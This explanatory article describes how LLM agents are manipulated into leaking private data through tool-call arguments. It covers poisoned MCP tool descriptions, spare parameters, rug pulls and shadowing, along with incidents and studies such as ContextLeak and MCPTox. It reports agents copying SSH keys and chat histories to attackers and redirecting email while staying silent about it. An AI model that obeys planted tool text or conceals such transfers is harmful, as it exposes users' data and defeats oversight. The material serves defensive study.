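# Covert data exfiltration by LLM agents through tool-call arguments

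## Agents, tool calls and the routes by which data leaves

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. Tools let it search the web, read a calendar, send email or query a company's customer records. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments, which are the values for the tool's parameters. The arguments go to whoever runs the tool.

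Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of private data to an outside party. An attacker can make the transfer covert by manipulating an agent into putting the data in a tool call's arguments. The tool still returns a correct answer, the agent completes the user's task, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because the user has already given the agent permission to read the data and to call the tool, and the leak uses both.

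### One turn of the loop

When a user asks for the weather in San Francisco, the host program, meaning the application around the model, sends the model the user's message and the definitions of the available tools. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define tools* uses a weather tool as its example. The definition has a name, a plain-text description of what the tool does, and two parameters, a location and a temperature unit, each with a line explaining what belongs there. Anthropic's software puts such definitions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, ahead of the developer's own instructions. The system prompt, the conversation and whatever the tools return make up the context, which is all the text the model sees at a given step.

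The model responds with a call to the weather tool and the argument "San Francisco, CA". Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The host program extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the model a new request with the original messages, the call and the result. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

The context grows with every round. Li and Xu (2026) write in *ToolMinimize* that one request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls. By the last call, the context may hold emails, files and search results unrelated to the tool being called, and the model writes each argument with all of that as input.

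A model and the tool it calls each receive little information about the other. The model never receives the tool's code, only its definition and results, so at the first call the definition is its only information about the tool. Anthropic tells developers that detailed descriptions are by far the most important factor in tool performance, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool, with an explanation of every parameter. This is good advice for legitimate tools, but it also means that whoever writes the description has a large influence on what the model puts in the arguments.

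Where a tool runs also affects when developers can inspect its arguments. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives information about such a call only after it has run. The application itself runs most other tools, so software or a person can inspect the arguments before the call is executed.

### What an MCP server supplies, and what it receives

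Developers often had to build a separate connector for each service an agent used. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gave them a common format and made it easy to use tools that third parties write and operate. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes MCP as a de facto standard whose "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model".

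In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is the application that holds the conversation and coordinates with the model. It creates a client for each connection, and each client communicates with one server. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet. On request, the server supplies a list of tool definitions much like the weather example, sometimes with annotations about how a tool behaves. The MCP specification requires clients to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The tool's description still has to reach the model, which otherwise has little basis for using the tool. The list can also change after installation, and the NSA notes that an approved server can often change its capabilities without new approval.

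One design principle of the Model Context Protocol is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers; the full history stays with the host. But the model has that history in its context and can write any part of it into an argument that accepts free text, so the separation depends on what the model writes. The specification recommends, but does not require, that clients show users the inputs before each call "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration".

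Several parties can see the arguments once the model has written them. The host can, and so can the company that runs the model. OpenAI, for instance, gives developers a record of each MCP call with both what the model sent and what the server returned, and by default asks for approval before any data goes to a server, though developers can switch approvals off. The server's operator sees the arguments as well, and from then on the operator's own retention rules apply. A customer whose data OpenAI keeps in Europe has that assurance only until the call goes out. Network equipment along the way may see some arguments too, because MCP lets a server designate parameters for copying into the headers of a web request, where proxies can read them. (The specification advises against doing this with passwords, keys or personal data.)

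All of this applies to honest servers. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* warns that any server can access whatever ChatGPT sends it, which may include sensitive details the user gave earlier in the conversation.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An outsider can influence tool-call arguments because a language model has no separate input for instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes how system instructions, user queries, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning all arrive as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which mark a passage as, say, the user's words or a tool's output. The tags indicate which text should carry authority, but nothing in the model enforces them. The paper cites work in which human testers and adaptive attacks routinely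 approach a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. This is an indirect injection because the candidate has no direct access to the system.

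The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C considers the comparison dangerous. Parameterised queries properly fixed SQL injection by making the database treat input as data whatever it contains. A language model only predicts the next token and does not separate data from instructions. David C's post therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the "confused deputy" of older security writing, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and wants designers to limit what a misled model can do. This is an expert's judgement, not a proof, but it explains the interest in defences outside the model, such as information-flow control, which labels data and checks the labels before the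 data moves.

Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool's description or other metadata. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated it in April 2025. A poisoned description normally enters the agent's context with the rest of the tool list, alongside legitimate guidance on using the tools, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to open a particular web page or email.

### The lethal trifecta

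An injected instruction can leak data only if the agent has access to that data and a way to send it out. Software developer Simon Willison's June 2025 blog post, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that become dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could transmit the data.

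An email assistant, almost by definition, processes untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical one, Email-Bot, which summarises new messages, reads the existing inbox for context and sends replies. Incoming mail is untrusted because anyone can write to the user. In Meta's scenario, a spam message instructs the assistant to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The stolen text leaves as an argument of the tool call that sends the email.

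Removing any one capability stops the attack. The assistant could process mail from trusted senders only, so that the spam never enters its context. It could run in a test environment with no real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Meta proposes that an agent have at most two of the three properties in any one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes any action that changes the state of a system. These restrictions have drawbacks. An assistant that ignores strangers is of little use for customer service, and an attacker can take over a trusted sender's account. Meta also acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

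Willison counts any web request as external communication, including one that loads an image, and even a link for the user to click. OpenAI describes a web page that instructs a model to look up a customer in a company's records and put the customer's email address into a URL. Fetching that URL discloses the customer's details, even if the records tool can only read. Queries to other tools can also leak data. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, shows that a research agent with access to both an Outlook mailbox and a remote tool can include text from the mailbox in a query to the remote tool. The agent's run often lasts more than ten minutes with no human in the loop. Data can also leave through parameters that a tool doesn't need, through calls that look like routine logging, or through a covert channel, hidden in text that looks ordinary.

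Willison lists well over a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, in which researchers had found similar leaks since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. That fix requires one company to control the whole product, and no company does when a user connects MCP servers from several sources. Even a single server can be enough to leak data. GitHub's official server could read public issues, which an attacker can file, as well as private repositories, and it could create pull requests that exposed the private material.

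OpenAI warns that even a server from a trusted developer can be vulnerable to injection, because the malicious text can come from other sources, such as a request that an attacker submits to a customer support system.

### Three conditions for a leak through a malicious tool

A malicious tool brings two parts of the trifecta with it. Its description is untrusted content and its arguments are a channel to the outside, so all that remains is for the agent to have something private in its context. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, break a leak of this kind into three conditions:

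1. The agent selects the malicious tool for the task.
2. The agent puts private data from its context into the arguments.
3. The tool's operator keeps the arguments or forwards them. In the version that Jia and colleagues study, the tool's code sends them to an address under the attacker's control.

Jia and colleagues observe that earlier research mostly addressed the first and third conditions, which are getting a tool chosen and building malicious code into it. The second matters because a tool typically has no access to the conversation unless the agent passes it to the tool. A weather tool that receives only "San Francisco, CA" learns nothing else from the conversation, even if its code is malicious.

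OpenAI gives the example of a flight-booking server whose schedule lookup has parameters for a summary of the conversation, the user's annual income and the user's home address. Looking up a flight schedule requires none of this information, and it leaks only if the agent fills in those parameters. OpenAI adds that a developer may sincerely consider such requests reasonable even when the user would not.

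The third condition is harder to meet when the tool runs on the user's own machine, because the tool must then open a connection to send the data out. The NSA recommends controlling such traffic with a filtering proxy or data loss prevention software. When the tool runs on a remote server, the host's call itself delivers the data, over a connection that the user wanted, and the operator only has to keep it. Li and Xu call an operator "semi-honest" if the tool works correctly but the operator logs the arguments for profiling, resale or surveillance.

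### Theft by code and oversharing by mistake

A tool whose code steals files directly is a different threat, because the agent only has to run it. If the tool inherits the agent's access to the file system, it can read what the agent stores between tasks, such as notes on the user's preferences, documents in a knowledge base or the list of installed tools. Jia and colleagues point out that such a tool has limited access to the current prompt and conversation, because it normally receives only what the agent passes as arguments. File permissions and encryption obstruct code that reads from storage, but they don't stop an agent from writing the same information into an argument. Jia and colleagues obtained lists of installed tools through arguments, without access to the files.

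An agent can also overshare without an attacker. Li and Xu give the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full street address when the city would have been enough, so the service's operator can infer the user's likely illness.

Li and Xu tested how often models include unnecessary private details in tool calls. They gave 20 everyday requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, and annotated which private details each tool needed. Under a standard prompt, between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained at least one unnecessary private detail. Instructions to minimise such data, with examples, reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. The models date from 2024 and every request was designed to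 contain personal information, so the rates do not carry over to current agents or to ordinary traffic. The results still show that a model can put private data in arguments without any malicious prompting.

The hospital's address looks the same in a log whether the model included it on its own or was induced to by a poisoned tool description. Anyone monitoring tool calls can therefore learn from the arguments alone that private data left, but not why.

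## Poisoned tool descriptions and the spare parameter

The first widely discussed case of tool poisoning used a tool that adds two numbers. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, named the attack. Later attacks follow the same pattern but often target more valuable data, with better timing.

### The addition tool

Invariant Labs built a tool that adds two numbers but has a third parameter, a free-text field for a side note that the addition doesn't use. The tool's description began with an accurate line about addition, followed by instructions for the model to read two files on the user's computer, put their contents in the spare field and keep quiet about it. The model receives the full description, while many client programs show the user a shortened version or nothing.

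The researchers connected the tool to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Because a coding agent can open files itself, the private data did not have to be in its context beforehand. One of the two files was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which typically contains the credentials for those servers. The other was the user's private SSH key, which works much like a password for logging in to remote machines. The agent read both files, copied them into the side note and called the tool, while the user saw an explanation of how addition works.

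Cursor asked for confirmation before the call, but the dialog showed only a short summary with the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out part of the arguments, including the entire SSH key, so anyone who approved the call would have thought they were approving an addition. The MCP specification's advice to show users the inputs before each call is meant for this situation, but Cursor followed it only nominally.

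In Invariant's published code, the server returns the sum and does nothing with the side note. That is enough to leak the data if the server is remote, but a server on the user's own machine must also send the note elsewhere. The version of the tool in Willison's blog post about the attack does this by posting the side note to an outside address before returning the answer.

Invariant published the output of its runs, which showed that the attack could work in a real product, but it gave no success rate. It named Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier among the providers it considered susceptible, although both of the experiments it published that day used Cursor. The company also sells security software for agents.

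### Parameter names without instructions

A tool's author may not need to write a malicious instruction. The AI security company HiddenLayer found that it could extract private context by choosing the right names for a tool's parameters. Its researchers gave a basic addition tool extra parameters named after things such as the system prompt, the model's reasoning and the conversation history. The model filled them with the matching information, whether or not the tool's code used it.

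In a follow-up on 29 May 2025, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025) tested five models directly: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and DeepSeek V3. They also tested the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps and Cursor, and obtained system prompts and other sensitive information in both settings. All of these models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how a current one would behave.

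A spare parameter changes what a reviewer has to look for. Invariant's description would alarm anyone who read it to the end, because documentation for an addition tool has no reason to mention SSH keys. A parameter for the conversation history contains no command, and an honest developer might include such a parameter, as in OpenAI's flight-booking example. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the tool needs the parameter, which is harder than spotting a suspicious sentence.

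### Influence before the first call

A server's tool descriptions are already in the agent's context, so the server can affect the agent's behaviour before the agent calls any of its tools and before the user has a call to approve. *Jumping the line*, which the security firm Trail of Bits published on 21 April 2025, calls this "line jumping". Embrace The Red's *MCP* confirmed the mechanism by having a model print the part of its system prompt that defines the tools. That part included the tools' titles, descriptions and parameter names, so an attacker can put text in any of them.

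Two days later, Trail of Bits applied this to chat logs. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a tool whose description instructs the model to act normally until the user types a certain everyday phrase, which eventually comes up in ordinary conversation, and then to forward the whole conversation so far. An attacker could also make the trigger a piece of sensitive data, such as an API key or an internal project name. The agent would then make very few suspicious calls, nearly all of them containing something worth stealing, and a short test of the tool would probably find nothing.

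### Changing the description after approval

Some clients ask the user to approve a server's tools at installation, but the server can later change the descriptions the user approved. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull" and compares it to attacks on package indexes such as Python's PyPI, where attackers have uploaded harmless packages and added malicious code later. MCP users are somewhat more exposed, because a developer has to install the new version of a package, whereas the operator of a remote MCP server can change a description without changing anything on the user's machine.

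A rug pull delivers a poisoned description when nobody is checking the tool's description. It can therefore use existing persuasion techniques, even in a description that a careful user would have rejected.

### Using one server to misuse another

In Invariant's other variant, "shadowing", the description of a tool on one server changes how the agent uses a tool on a different, trusted server. This variant does not use the spare parameter.

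Invariant tested this in Cursor with two servers, a trusted one that offered a tool for sending email and a malicious one that offered another addition tool. The addition tool's description gave a false technical reason why all email had to go to a particular address, which belonged to the attacker. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, the agent sent the message to the attacker instead. The agent did not mention the change in its visible replies, so it showed only in the arguments of the email call.

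The agent did not need to call the addition tool, so the attacker only needs to get the tool listed. This removes the requirement that the agent select the malicious tool, which is one of the three conditions Jia and colleagues set for a leak through such a tool. Because an email tool must have a recipient and a body, there is also no odd extra field for a reviewer to question.

A week after the first disclosure, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a rug pull. The agent is connected to a trusted server that reads and sends the user's WhatsApp messages, and to an attacker's server that supplies a fact of the day. On first launch, the fact tool has an innocent description, which the user approves. On the second launch, the server replaces it with one that contains instructions about WhatsApp. The next time the user sends a message, the agent addresses it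 to the attacker's number and adds the chat history already in its context from an earlier request. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't prevent this because it protects messages on their way to the recipient, who is now the attacker.

The user still had to confirm the message, and this time the dialog showed the arguments, but in a misleading way. The recipient appeared only as a phone number, which means little to someone who relies on a contact list. The message looked like a short greeting because the chat history was past the right edge of the box, and the interface hid the scrollbar.

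Invariant notes that running the malicious server in a sandbox, which limits what its code can reach, would not have helped. The server's code does nothing harmful. All of the harm comes from the agent following text that the server is supposed to supply.

On 9 April the company added an experiment with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing an injection, and the agent read it when it listed recent chats. This leaked the user's contacts, but only after the researchers adapted the text from the earlier experiment to its new surroundings. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, partly because developers train models to rank instructions by source, and that results are less prominent in the context. This is a hypothesis from one experiment. If it is right, a tool description is a better place for an injection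 than the emails and web pages that most discussions of prompt injection are about.

### Microsoft's invoice scenario

The 2025 demonstrations used toy tools on a developer's computer. On 30 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a scenario from its incident response team that sets the same attack in a company's finance department.

The company has built an agent to help analysts with supplier invoices. It uses an internal database of approved suppliers, an Outlook connection, and a third-party MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details against an outside reference. The manager responsible for the service reviewed and approved the third-party server, but nobody carried out a separate security review.

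Then a developer pushes an update to the third-party server. The update leaves the tool's name and user-facing summary unchanged but adds a passage to the formatting guidance in the longer description, which only the model reads. The passage instructs the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the call as an additional parameter, supposedly to help detect fraud. The change takes effect immediately in configurations that don't require new approval when a description changes.

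An analyst later asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent gathers the thirty invoices and sends the summary along with the bank details. The server returns a plausible validation and forwards the summary to an address the attacker controls. The analyst gets an answer that looks normal, and the default settings may not trigger an alert.

Each step looks authorised on its own. The company approved the tool. The database query runs with the analyst's permissions, which cover those invoices. The outgoing call goes to a server on the company's list of permitted destinations. Microsoft concludes that the weakness lies in the trust boundary between the systems, and that changing a tool's description can redirect an agent as effectively as changing its system prompt. A supplier that controls a tool description therefore has something close to the power to edit the agent's system prompt,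 which most companies would not give an outsider without review.

It is unclear whether this particular theft ever took place. Microsoft writes that the techniques were "observed in 2026" against a growing range of enterprise agents, but it does not disclose any affected organisation, and its account reads as a composite. Most of the remedies it recommends are its own products. The scenario is more useful for explaining why ordinary access controls miss the attack than for judging how common it is.

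### A rug pull in the wild

Firmer evidence that someone has tried this outside a laboratory came in August 2026, when *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) described a campaign that the company Pillar Security had found on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 10 August, one account submitted 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects) within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added a remote MCP server to the project's configuration, four pointed to a hidden local script instead, and two asked for a listing in a directory.

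The server offered two tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. Both worked normally at first. The server counted each client's calls, and after the third it began to supply different descriptions and prompts. These contained instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to conceal the search. A reviewer who read the descriptions and tried a tool once or twice would have seen nothing wrong.

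Pillar's researchers confirmed what the server did by triggering the change themselves with harmless requests, and the result matched the server's public source code. The attempt was real, though apparently clumsy. Fogel does not report any agent that obeyed the instructions or any user who lost data. At the time of review, none of the 23 requests had been merged; 19 were closed and four were still open.

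### postmark-mcp, where the agent was not deceived

The best-known malicious MCP server, postmark-mcp, worked differently. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that someone had copied the official MCP server for Postmark, an email-sending service, and published the copy under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, fifteen versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put a hidden copy (BCC) address on every outgoing email.

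The agent filled in the recipient, subject and text that the user wanted, and the server's code then added the extra recipient. The attack used no poisoned description or spare parameter, and a user who inspected every argument in full would have found nothing wrong. A better model wouldn't have helped either, since the agent had no information about the change.

Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), an advisory dated 26 September, lists versions 1.0.16 and later as malicious and credits Koi's Idan Dardikman with the discovery. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package, according to The Hacker News (2025). The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this does not remove copies already installed.

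The scale is uncertain. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the attacker. It based these numbers on 1,500 downloads a week and on guesses that a fifth were in active use and that each organisation accounted for 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi acknowledges that it was guessing, but its figure of 300 also treats every active download as a separate organisation. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, reports 1,643 downloads in total in *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025).

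ThaiCERT dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the fifteen clean versions covered only about two days. That conflicts with Koi's account of trust built up over a long time and then betrayed, which it uses to warn that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. Users probably trusted the tool more for the known company's name than for its record.

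### Incidents in autumn 2026

Attacks involving MCP servers had victims in the autumn of 2026, but the published cases did not depend on a poisoned description. The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. The server was legitimate but badly protected, and an attacker used a flaw in it to read its users' session tokens, the temporary credentials that keep someone logged in. The attacker compromised 56 customer projects, according to the company's incident report, as recounted in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026).

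The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), published on 3 December, covers an operation investigated by the security firm Apiiro. Two servers posed as helpers for traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. When an agent started one of them on a Windows computer, the server installed software that steals data and replaces any cryptocurrency address the user copies with one of the attackers'. In Apiiro's test, this began before the agent's first tool call, so a prompt to approve a later call would have come too late. The attackers' addresses received about $49,900, but this doesn't measure victims' losses, and Apiiro didn't say how many victims there were.

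The security company Island found the same method on a larger scale earlier in the year, in a wave that peaked in April. More than 800 GitHub repositories posed as MCP servers or as "skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do, and delivered malware in ZIP files. Some recorded attacks do use prompt injection. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists it among the techniques that the cloud security firm Wiz observed against MCP servers, alongside credential theft and cryptocurrency mining, but Wiz was running honeypots, decoy systems with no real users.

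Invariant Labs, Trail of Bits and HiddenLayer all reported their own demonstrations, and neither Microsoft nor Fogel names anyone who lost data to a poisoned description. There isn't enough public evidence to tell why. Criminals may find it easier to run code on a victim's machine than to manipulate an agent, or such leaks may happen and go unnoticed because the attack leaves a completed task and a log full of authorised calls.

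### What the proposed fixes would stop

In April 2025, Invariant Labs proposed three remedies, each of which stops only some attacks. The first is for clients to show users the full tool descriptions and clearly distinguish what users normally see from what the model sees. Invariant's experiments support showing users the full arguments too. The second is for clients to pin servers and tools, which means recording the approved version and refusing to use a changed one. The third is to set stricter limits on what data can pass between servers.

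| Attack | Showing descriptions and arguments in full | Pinning the approved description | Separating servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description poisoned from the start, with a spare parameter | Yes, if the user reads them | No | Only if the data comes from another server |
| Rug pull | Yes, if the client also shows the new description | Yes | Only if the data comes from another server |
| Shadowing | Yes, if the user checks the arguments | Only if the description changed after approval | Yes |
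| Injection in an incoming message | Arguments only | No | No, if one server both reads and sends |
| Malicious server code, as in postmark-mcp | No | No | No |

Displaying arguments in full helps only if someone reads them. It would have exposed the SSH key in Cursor's dialog and the chat history in the WhatsApp message. But a business agent may make dozens of calls for one task, and few people will read every argument to the end. Invariant also warns that a model can encode the data it sends, so the user may see the whole argument without recognising the data. Full display works best for rare and consequential actions, such as sending money or writing to someone outside the company.

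Pinning is the direct defense against a rug pull, but the term covers two different measures. One is for a developer to pin the version of a package, so that the computer keeps running the code it already has. This would have protected anyone who pinned an early version of postmark-mcp, but not those who first installed the malicious version. It also can't prevent changes to a remote server, because the user doesn't hold the server's code.

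The other measure is to pin the description. The client computes a hash of the text, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does, and compares it with the previous one each time the server supplies its tools. Pinning the package version would not have stopped Deadbugz, because its malicious text was in the source code from the start and appeared only after the third call, when a hash of the description would have changed. The check has to cover the descriptions that the agent itself receives, because the server counted calls separately for each client, and a scanner that only listed the tools would have kept getting the harmless version.

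The fingerprint should also include the parameters, given HiddenLayer's results with parameter names alone. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) advises companies to record descriptions, parameter definitions and permissions when they deploy a tool, and to review later changes before sensitive use. A fingerprint cannot show whether the original was safe. Alfred and Bob (2026) acknowledge in *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* that if a server was already poisoned when they first approved it, their scanner stores the poisoned text as the good version. Frequent legitimate updates are also a problem, since each one needs a fresh approval and users may learn to approve them without checking.

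Separating servers addresses shadowing, which works only because the agent reads every server's descriptions in the same context. A user can get a crude form of separation by never connecting an unfamiliar server in the same session as email or messaging, but combining services is much of the reason for having an agent. A simple ban on passing data between servers would not work in Microsoft's scenario, because the bank-detail checker needs some supplier data from the company's database. Instead, the system needs a rule that lets one supplier's account number through but blocks a summary of thirty invoices. This requires a policy about particular data and destinations, enforced by software outside the model.

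None of the three would have stopped postmark-mcp once the malicious version was in place, because the user had to trust the server with the email to send it. Checking who publishes a package would have helped, as would restricting which addresses the company's mail system delivers to. Microsoft recommends a list of approved publishers for the same reason, and also recommends naming an owner for every third-party server before it goes into production.

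Much of this work falls to the people who build and run clients. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the protocol's large revision of 28 July 2026 shifted more of the security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they connect. Kale builds such systems and wrote this as an opinion piece, but the point fits the earlier cases. Fogel asks client builders to treat any change to an approved tool's definition as a security event and to require fresh approval before the new text can influence sensitive actions. Fogel also wants a fixed policy to keep governing credential reads and outgoing email, whatever instructions a tool description contains.

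## How often agents hand over private context

The 2025 demonstrations showed that agents can put private data into tool calls, but did not measure how often they do. Two studies have since tested a range of models with poisoned tool descriptions. Jia and colleagues measured how often agents chose a malicious tool and how much of their context the agents passed to it. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) measured how often a poisoned description led an agent to misuse other tools. Model developers also publish injection tests, which cover newer models.

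### Selection and similarity

Jia and colleagues report the selection rate, which is the share of simulated users for whom the agent called the malicious tool. For those users only, they measure a second quantity by comparing the call's arguments with the private text in the context.

The main comparison uses edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If A is the argument and C is the private text, the edit distance score is

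EDS(A, C) = 1 − Lev(A, C) / max(|A|, |C|)

where Lev(A, C) is the edit distance and |A| and |C| are the lengths of the two texts in tokens. An exact copy scores 1.

Suppose the private text is "please find a quiet cafe near the station", with each word counted as one token. An agent that writes "find a cafe near the station" has dropped two of the eight words, so the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. An agent that writes "quiet cafe close to station" reveals about as much, but its version is five edits from the original, so the score is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. Jia and colleagues allow for paraphrase by also reporting an embedding similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. For lists of installed tools, they count how many of the real names appear in the arguments.

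None of these scores measures harm. An agent that copied only a password from a long conversation would score close to zero on edit distance.

An attack that gets agents to call a malicious tool more often doesn't necessarily get them to reveal more of the user's request. Jia and colleagues found this when they adapted older attacks to the same task. With a generic prompt injection, agents chose the malicious tool for only 14% of users, but when they did, the arguments matched the user's request with a score of 0.84. With ToolTweak, an attack designed to make agents more likely to choose a tool, the selection rate was 20% and the score was just 0.17.

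### Results on the model used in training

The main test had 200 simulated users, spread evenly over ten subjects such as email, medicine and travel. Their requests came from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use tasks, and GPT-4o wrote three rounds of earlier conversation for each user. The agent ran on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Jia and colleagues had also developed the attack on this model, so the test favours the attacker.

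The agent chose the malicious tool for 92% of users when the target was the user's current request, 89% when it was the conversation history and 86% when it was the list of installed tools. The edit distance score was 0.99 for requests and 0.85 for histories. The agent disclosed an average of 65% of the names in the tool lists.

The result for conversation histories is more worrying. Many legitimate tools need some version of the user's request, so it isn't very unusual for an agent to repeat the request word for word. But the agent also copied most of the earlier conversation, which was related to the request but did not overlap with it.

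Random choice provides a baseline for these selection rates. Jia and colleagues developed the attack on simulated users who each had three to five legitimate tools. With the malicious tool added to the list, an agent picking at random would choose it between a sixth and a quarter of the time. The measured rates are far higher, but the generic injection, at 14%, did no better than chance.

The test covers a single decision rather than a whole task. In most cases the malicious tool was the agent's first and only call, so the context did not yet contain emails, files or other results from legitimate tools. Jia and colleagues leave the study of how such results could be stolen to future work. The test also does not establish that the user would have received a normal answer afterwards, which a covert leak requires.

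### Transfer to other models and to Claude Code

An attacker usually can't know which model a victim's agent runs on, so Jia and colleagues tried the attack unchanged on six other models.

| Model | Request: selection rate | Request: score | History: selection rate | History: score | Tool list: selection rate | Tool list: share of names disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B (used in training) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
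| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The attack worked less well on the six other models than on Qwen-3-8B, mainly because they chose the malicious tool less often. Once they chose it, they copied about as much as Qwen-3-8B did, and all six disclosed a larger share of the tool names. The attack also worked on unfamiliar tasks. With users from a second dataset and topics not used to develop the attack, Qwen-3-8B chose the malicious tool for 83% of users when the target was the request, 74% when it was the history and 70% when it was the tool list.

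The most realistic test used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jia and colleagues connected 20 tools through MCP: the ones the request needed, various distractors and one malicious tool designed to collect the conversation history. For this test, they had developed the attack against Qwen-3.5-9B, without using Claude. The agent chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 runs. In those runs, the edit distance score was 0.77 and the embedding similarity was 0.96, so the agent passed on nearly everything of substance.

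The 22% rate comes from only 100 runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 15% to 31%. If the runs without a leak count as zero, the average edit distance score over all 100 is about 0.17, much lower than anything in the table. Sonnet 4.6 may be more resistant than the other models, or the attack may have been weaker because Sonnet had 20 tools to choose from. Jia and colleagues found elsewhere that the attack on tool lists weakened as the number of legitimate tools grew. Random choice among 20 tools would pick the malicious one 5% of the time, so 22% is still more than four times chance. Separating the two explanations would require running Sonnet with five tools, or Qwen with 20.

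A user who has installed the tool will make more than one request, so the chance of at least one leak over a week of use is probably higher than 22%. How much higher depends on whether the attack fails at random or consistently on certain kinds of request.

### MCPTox

The older of the two studies, from August 2025, tested models that are now out of date. Wang and colleagues took the definitions of 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and put a poisoned tool alongside them in the agent's context. They gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded which tools it called and with what arguments. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

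A run counted as a success if the agent used one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description, for example to read a private key. The average success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%. The lowest was 5.1%, for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. DeepSeek-R1 was at 70.9%, GPT-4o-mini at 61.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 34.3%.

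The most successful descriptions, which worked in 46.7% of cases, changed the arguments of a call the user wanted anyway, as with the redirected email in Invariant Labs' shadowing experiment. Descriptions that added a separate action worked 36.7% of the time when the user asked for what the poisoned tool seemed to offer, and 26.7% when the user asked for something else. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder for the model to notice because the call still matches the user's request.

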